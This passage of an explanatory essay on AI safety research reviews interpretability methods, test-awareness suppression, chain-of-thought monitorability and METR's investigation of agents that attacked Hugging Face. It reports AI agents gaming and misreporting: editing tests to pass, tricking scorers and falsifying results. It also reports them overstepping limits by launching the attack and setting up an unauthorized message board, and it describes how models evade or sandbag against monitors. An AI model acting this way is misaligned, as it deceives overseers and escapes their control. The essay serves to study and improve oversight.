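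But the researchers had an easier task than most auditors, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. When they set the test prompts aside and used only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 whose activity had risen most. Someone reading the list might have noticed them, but would have needed examples of the misbehaviour to show that they caused it. The toxic persona feature was also hardly active in some models trained on answers written by people, even though these models became slightly incoherent and gave a few harmful answers.

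In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took a broader measurement of how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They built on the *persona vectors* of Chen and colleagues (2025), which are directions in a model's activations that govern character traits. Lu and colleagues asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For each role they collected 1,200 answers, discarded those in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. They also averaged the activations over the model's normal answers. The average for normal answers minus the average for all the roles gives a direction they call the *Assistant Axis*.

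Projecting a model's activations onto this direction measures how assistant-like the model is at a given moment. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

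The same direction can also keep a model in character. Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection and raised the activations h whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. Applying the formula in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character. The models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. But these attacks normally worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed.

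A model's character is only a rough guide to what it will do. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then made a harmful request, its position on the axis accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often it complied. A model playing a demon complies more often than one playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant. A model could also stay in character while pursuing an unwanted aim, such as getting high ratings, because acting like a good assistant would help it get them.

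### Whether the model has noticed the test

Tests for misbehaviour are of little use if the model behaves well because it recognises them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

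Anthropic's researchers looked for the model's representation of being tested in order to suppress it. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they made steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features and from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a scenario as fiction and another that introduces it as real. When they steered the model away from representing a test, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

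The result was less alarming than the rise from 0% to 8% suggests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppression made the model mention tests much less often but increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases. Even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The 8% also doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to elicit misbehaviour.

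Steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour by disturbing something else in the model. Researchers can check for this by adding random vectors of the same size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports this check on a small Llama model. A direction separating tests from real use affected performance on three tasks, and random vectors reproduced none of the effects. But a vector can pass this check even if researchers have misunderstood what it represents. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features increased its awareness of tests about as much as steering it with scheming features. A model may recognise a test partly because it is trying to work out what the researchers want.

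Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't always reveal worse behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so in a 49-billion-parameter model left its measured self-preservation almost unchanged. Steering the model towards awareness lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while its use of words about testing rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. Without steering, the model may have been aware of being tested too rarely for suppression to make a difference.

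A prompt sometimes works better than a steering vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not a test brought the marker's frequency close to zero, and no steering vector worked as well. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can test a model that is already in use.

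Anthropic has kept using checks of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing that model's test awareness made it somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a developer, but had limited effects on other tests. The model might therefore be easier to misuse in practice than the tests suggest. But considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case it would do the same with real users, and suppressing this step would make it look worse than it is. Mowshowitz thinks this would be fairly easy to test.

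*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test-awareness rate of about 29%, measured from the model's internals. Steering against this awareness again increased cooperation with misuse, though the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic also used interpretability to examine some reckless actions that Claude Mythos 5 took in pursuit of users' goals, and concluded that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Such a finding helps developers tell recklessness from misunderstanding, which they would fix in different ways.

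Outside evaluators face the same problem and may not have access to a model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. If suppression works, it makes existing test results more believable. But those results still apply only to the tested scenarios, whereas developers who knew the model's goal could learn something about other scenarios as well.

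### Giving up on full understanding

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to work out everything a network computes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* instead proposes choosing a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe and measuring progress on a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that should show whether a method will help with future ones. For example, researchers who want to stop future models from acting differently in tests could see which method best suppresses test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Under this approach, they would try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and steering.

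The team gives several reasons for the change. Networks spread features across neurons and layers, and when researchers remove one part, others may compensate. Models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, which makes the whole computation far more complicated. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations only approximately, and the team sees no sign that this error will disappear.

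The team's work on sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. For much of 2024, the team tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but it couldn't tell how much a better score mattered. It learned more once it tried to use the features for something. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders are good for finding explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors do better.

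This approach can produce useful results even if a model has no goal to find, but it does not aim for a guarantee. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want. A good score on a proxy task can also be misleading. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model explicitly telling itself to lie, which would score perfectly on a test full of such cases but fail on real deception.

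Critics think the approach could also lead researchers to neglect understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, but are judged by the same measures. The interpretability work that survives will therefore be whatever outperforms the less demanding methods, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important discoveries seldom come with a plan for using them; Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

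### The case for continuing

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small clue, whereas a debugger lets a programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Researchers who understand why a safety method works can also better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems may be very different from current ones.

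The author's evidence of progress comes from simple behaviours. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these explanations come from new models that researchers trained to have few connections, so they don't yet show that anyone could explain an existing model as simply. The author also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding.

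One commenter doubts that full understanding is possible, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can keep in mind. Being certain of the answer to even one question would also require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain, the commenter sees little difference between their approach and the pragmatic one.

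Another commenter sees an important difference between relying on an internal signal and understanding the whole mechanism. Whenever developers choose or train models using such a signal, they favour models in which it gives a good reading, including those that misbehave without setting it off. If a monitor checks one known direction, for instance, the misbehaviour could come to depend on another. Researchers who understood the whole mechanism would be harder to fool and could correct the problem at its source. The commenter thinks ambitious work could still succeed in time, particularly if AI systems do much of it.

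A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether researchers might explain a model on each small region of its data without finding any explanation that covers all the regions. We would expect something like this if language models are lookup tables of shallow circuits. Full understanding would then be a very long catalogue of mechanisms, and developers could rely on the catalogue only if they knew that it omitted nothing dangerous.

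### A coding agent that tampers with tests

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs. The agent changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It usually repairs the code, but sometimes, after several failures, it edits a test to make it pass and reports that it has fixed the bug. Suppose also that no part of the agent represents a lasting goal of passing tests, and that repeated failure makes it more likely to take a shortcut.

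| What researchers read | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The agent represents the bug as still there while reporting a fix | What else the agent would do to get a test to pass |
| Character | Training has made the agent generally more deceitful | Tampering by an agent that otherwise acts like a good assistant |
| A state such as "this is going badly" | The risk of tampering is rising | Tampering at the first attempt because it is quicker |
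| Tampering itself | Many cases like those used to build the detector | New ways of cheating |
| The whole mechanism | What leads to tampering, even in untested circumstances | Nothing in principle, but no current method can do this for a large agent |

The Assistant Axis would probably show nothing unusual, because Lu and colleagues found that models stay in character when they help with code. The toxic persona feature might do better. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tasks and compared it with a version that hadn't learned to cheat. Both versions scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in the cheating one. That version was also more likely to bluff about answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. The feature correctly indicated a problem here, although it was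 less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a more specific warning sign. Without using any examples of cheating, the researchers found a direction in several models' activations that represents things going badly. They then told the models that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. The activations moved further along the direction as N rose, but not as M rose. From steering experiments, the researchers concluded that this state causes cheating. A company could therefore have someone check the agent's work whenever the state becomes strong, but it would have to accept false alarms, because an honest agent that keeps failing may well be in the same state.

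Researchers can also train a detector on cheating itself. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), detectors for three small model families had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.96 when the models had trained on at least some examples of cheating. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on the models' answers. *hacktrace* (2026) cites studies that raise doubts about whether a detector trained on one version of an agent will still work after more training changes the agent.

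The company doesn't need interpretability to detect edits to the test files, because a short program can compare the files before and after the agent's work. The agent could still cheat without changing those files, by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Interpretability becomes more useful when cheating is hard to see in the finished code, or when the company wants to know why the agent cheated. Nanda suggests that finding the cause will matter when someone catches a model doing something suspicious, such as putting a security flaw in important monitoring software. Developers may not take the incident seriously until somebody can show whether the model acted deliberately or was only confused.

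### Situations nobody has sampled

Suppose the same agent would also switch off a program that monitors its work, but only if the program is blocking a task and the agent has permission to change it. If no test combines those two conditions, the developers never see the agent do this, and its activations during the tests may show no sign that it would. A log of its beliefs could be accurate for every test without mentioning the monitoring program. Chalmers distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network holds in its activations, from those that are only dispositions, which it holds in its weights. Most methods that researchers use on large models read activations.

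Rare situations are easy to miss even in a large set of tests. If the two conditions occur together in one task out of every 100,000, and developers test the agent on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks, they have about a 90% chance of never seeing the combination. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, it will come up about ten times. Developers can create rare situations on purpose, but only the ones they think of.

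Evaluators also have to make their tests convincing. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet uses AI for. A model could reasonably suspect from the content of such a task alone that it is a test. If people later give models the same tasks for real, the models would probably suspect a test then too, so their behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide to their behaviour in real use. In that case, suppressing the suspicion could make the test less realistic.

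The toxic persona feature was more active on the test prompts even when the model's answers were still harmless, which suggests that a disposition sometimes shows in a model's activations before it shows in its answers. But Wang and colleagues were studying a change that affected the model's behaviour in many areas. A disposition that depends on one rare combination of circumstances may have no effect on activations the rest of the time.

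The disposition is in the weights even when nothing triggers it, which is the best argument for continuing ambitious interpretability work. But researchers who don't know what to look for would need something close to a full understanding of the model to find it, and Nanda's team no longer expects to get one.

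## Making goals and plans readable by design

Developers who don't expect to find a goal in a model's weights can try to put its goals and plans where people can read them. Many AI agents already write out much of their planning as a chain of thought. Developers could also build a system from separate parts, so that they know from the start where the goal and the planner are.

### Why long plans end up in the text

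A long task can require more sequential steps than a network can perform in one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the limit for the largest Gemma 3 model at 11,662 steps per token, so a chain of a million steps would take at least 86 passes, and the model would have to write at least 85 tokens along the way. Text is also a convenient place to store information. An agent that has spent six hours on a program can reread its own note about which file to change last.

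But 85 tokens is only about 60 words, and the model doesn't have to use them to describe its plan. Models usually write far more than that, partly out of habit. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning relies on this habit as well as on the model's need to write, and the habit could disappear before the need does.

When a model plans in writing, there is less reason to assume that the goal and the search process are inside the network. On a long task, the goal may be in the user's request and the plan in the text the model writes, while the network computes only the next step.

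A written plan does well on most of the five tests. It is readable and in one place, and anyone can replace "fix the bug" with "write a report on the bug". It is harder to tell whether the model uses the plan. If a model chooses an action before writing a plausible justification for it, editing the justification won't change the action.

### How much the reasoning reveals

In 2025, OpenAI introduced tests of *monitorability*, how well a second model, the monitor, can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what that model writes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. But researchers worried that changes in training or increases in model size could remove this advantage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several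 OpenAI researchers had co-authored a paper that year calling reasoning monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these tests to Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly released. In some tests, the experimenters add a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, it has to identify which steps the model took, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent ones it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

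Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, often leaving out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained on two tests. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

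Astra is also much better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In one example, the question asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra's reasoning was about sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly.

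In that example, Astra clearly didn't find the answer through its written reasoning. But a model can recall a name in a single pass, so this doesn't show that Astra could hide the planning of a long task. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The company concludes that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

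A critical commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, disputes this conclusion. A model could do most of its work visibly and leave out only the part that reveals its purpose, just as someone who knows the police read their notebook can still write down train times but omit the reason for the journey.

Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models could. According to the same commentary, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematical problems that take a person about 30 minutes. That is roughly ten times as long as for the earlier models. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

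Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors. When told to do badly on purpose, Astra could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. In one test, just learning that a monitor was present led Astra to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

OpenAI also maintains that Astra is better behaved than Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But flags include only what a monitor detects. If both models misbehave ten times, and the monitor catches eight of Sol's cases but only four of Astra's, Astra gets half as many flags without behaving any better. This problem matters less for openly destructive actions, which a monitor can recognise without reading the model's reasoning.

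### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI tries not to let a model's written reasoning affect its reward in training. Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll edit the test so that it passes" and then does so. If a grader lowers the reward because of that sentence, the agent can avoid the penalty either by leaving the test alone or by leaving out the sentence. Training would reinforce both, and the second would make the agent harder to catch.

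OpenAI hasn't always kept to this rule. It admitted that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent models, and presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. Even so, Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating why, but found that this control increased as Astra got better at working without written reasoning.

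*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general improvement can't explain such a large change, and suggests the training data may now contain many examples of companies monitoring their models' reasoning. Nobody has yet publicly tested these explanations against each other. If OpenAI is right, keeping graders away from the reasoning is not enough to keep it informative.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

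In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to work out why. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

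METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and labelled the reasons that appeared in it, which could be more than one per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
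| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they believe these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

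The agents' conduct supports METR's conclusion. Before the attack, they had found a forbidden way to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so more answers would have been of little use. METR understands that OpenAI had set up no such check, and that the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. Someone who knew the real scoring rules but hadn't seen the agents' reasoning would have found it hard to explain why they carried on. The reasoning showed that they held a false belief about the scoring, which, together with a wish to pass the test, explains what they did.

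A wish to pass doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help others. These agents wrote about their duty to "peers" or "the collective". They may already have had this preference, since an OpenAI researcher said that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Or they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions, in which case their goal was a prompted one that came from other agents. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

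A table of motives makes some of the agents' reasoning look more orderly than it was. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. One knew it was going beyond its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, largely because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule this out. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that the agents had falsified, though all the examples METR found were small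 and obvious tests. The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why.

The investigators also couldn't experiment on the main model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated. For example, they couldn't tell a new copy that nobody would check its transcript, then see whether it submitted its answer and stopped. The motive was readable and fits the agents' conduct, but nobody has tested it by intervention.

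METR's findings about what the agents did *not* think are weaker. It found very little reasoning about deceiving people. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. An agent's statement that it wants to trick the scorer is fairly good evidence of its aim, but silence about deceiving people could mean either that the agent has no such aim or that it doesn't need to write about it.

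### Building in a world model and a goal

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, points out that Wentworth's proposal would also work if programmers built the search process themselves. He has in mind *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, and uses those predictions to choose between plans. A learned value function estimates how good each outcome would be. Developers would look for concepts in the world model and set those concepts' values by hand.

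Take a cleaning robot that scores plans like this:

score = 10 × (chance of clean floors) − 20 × (chance that the owner is upset)

Cleaning around the owner's belongings has a 90% chance of producing clean floors and a 5% chance of upsetting the owner, so it scores 9 − 1 = 8. Throwing the belongings away would certainly produce clean floors but has a 60% chance of upsetting the owner, so it scores 10 − 12 = −2. If an engineer changed the penalty for upsetting the owner from 20 to zero, throwing the belongings away would score higher, 10 to 9. The robot would then pursue a different goal with the same knowledge of floors, belongings and people.

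In such a system, we already know that a search process exists and where it is. But Byrnes lists several open problems, including how to decide which values to give to which concepts. Another is that concepts may stop working in unusual cases, either because the system learns something new or because it generates an unusual plan. Suppose the robot learned "upset" from the faces of people in the room. Throwing everything away while the owner is abroad would then score a full 10, and a good planner would find that plan.

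A young system also won't yet have learned the concepts that its developers want it to value. Byrnes thinks a good *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the system can do little harm, might get it safely through this period. Finally, someone has to find the concepts inside the learned world model. Researchers can look for the concept of a dog by showing the system dogs and seeing which neurons respond. They can't show the system its own intentions this way, so the concepts for those may be especially hard to find.

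The value function usually estimates long-term results that the planner doesn't have time to work out, and it learned those estimates under the old goal. Xu's objection about Stockfish therefore applies here too, and a system with a new goal may plan badly until it has learned new estimates.

### Aims in the learned parts

Developers can also keep the goal and plan in ordinary software and use a learned model only for specific tasks. A travel-booking program might store the destination in one field and the itinerary in another, and use a language model only to suggest hotels. Its users could read and change both fields.

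A readable goal outside a model doesn't determine what the model aims at. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a written task and an instruction to solve it only by the intended method. They discussed this restriction at length and put great effort into getting around it.

A learned part could also influence the outcome without changing the stored goal. Suppose a model generates five plans and the software picks the one that best serves the goal. If the model tended to generate plans that gave it more access to the company's computers, all five could do so. Changing the goal would then change only which of the five the software picked.

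An outside planner can sometimes correct for a model's biases. The chess network that Sandmann and colleagues studied often abandoned a winning sacrifice for a safer move, although a tree search strongly favoured the sacrifice. A tree search can check the network's suggested moves because the rules of chess are known exactly. Nobody has exact rules for how a business plan will turn out, so the planner would have to rely on a model to predict the results, and that model might be biased too. Using separate models to suggest plans and to predict their results would help, but less so if both had learned the same bias from similar training data.

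### What readability costs

Keeping a model's reasoning in words can take more computing power than other designs need. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) describes *looped transformers*, which pass activations through the same group of layers several times before producing any text. In some studies, they matched ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for the largest models, a developer that avoided looped transformers to keep reasoning in words would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

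Astra uses this method in part of its network. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the method so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies following its example and taking the method further.

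Monitors generally do better with more text, so developers could instead make models reason at greater length. That would make each task slower and more expensive, and the extra text might not contain the information the monitor needs. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites a test in which asking Astra to be easier to monitor did not make its cheating easier to detect.

It is harder to estimate how much building in a separate planner would hurt a model's performance or efficiency. It might even help, if Flint is right that separate parts can save computation. In chess and Go, adding a tree search to a network makes it play better, but those games have exact rules and a clear definition of winning. For a task such as running a project, someone would first have to express the goal in a form the planner can use, and anything left out would not affect how the planner compares plans.

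Competition makes any such drawback harder to accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. According to Kahn, Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with detailed technical specifications. If every company had to keep its models' reasoning readable, none would lose customers to a rival that had stopped doing so.
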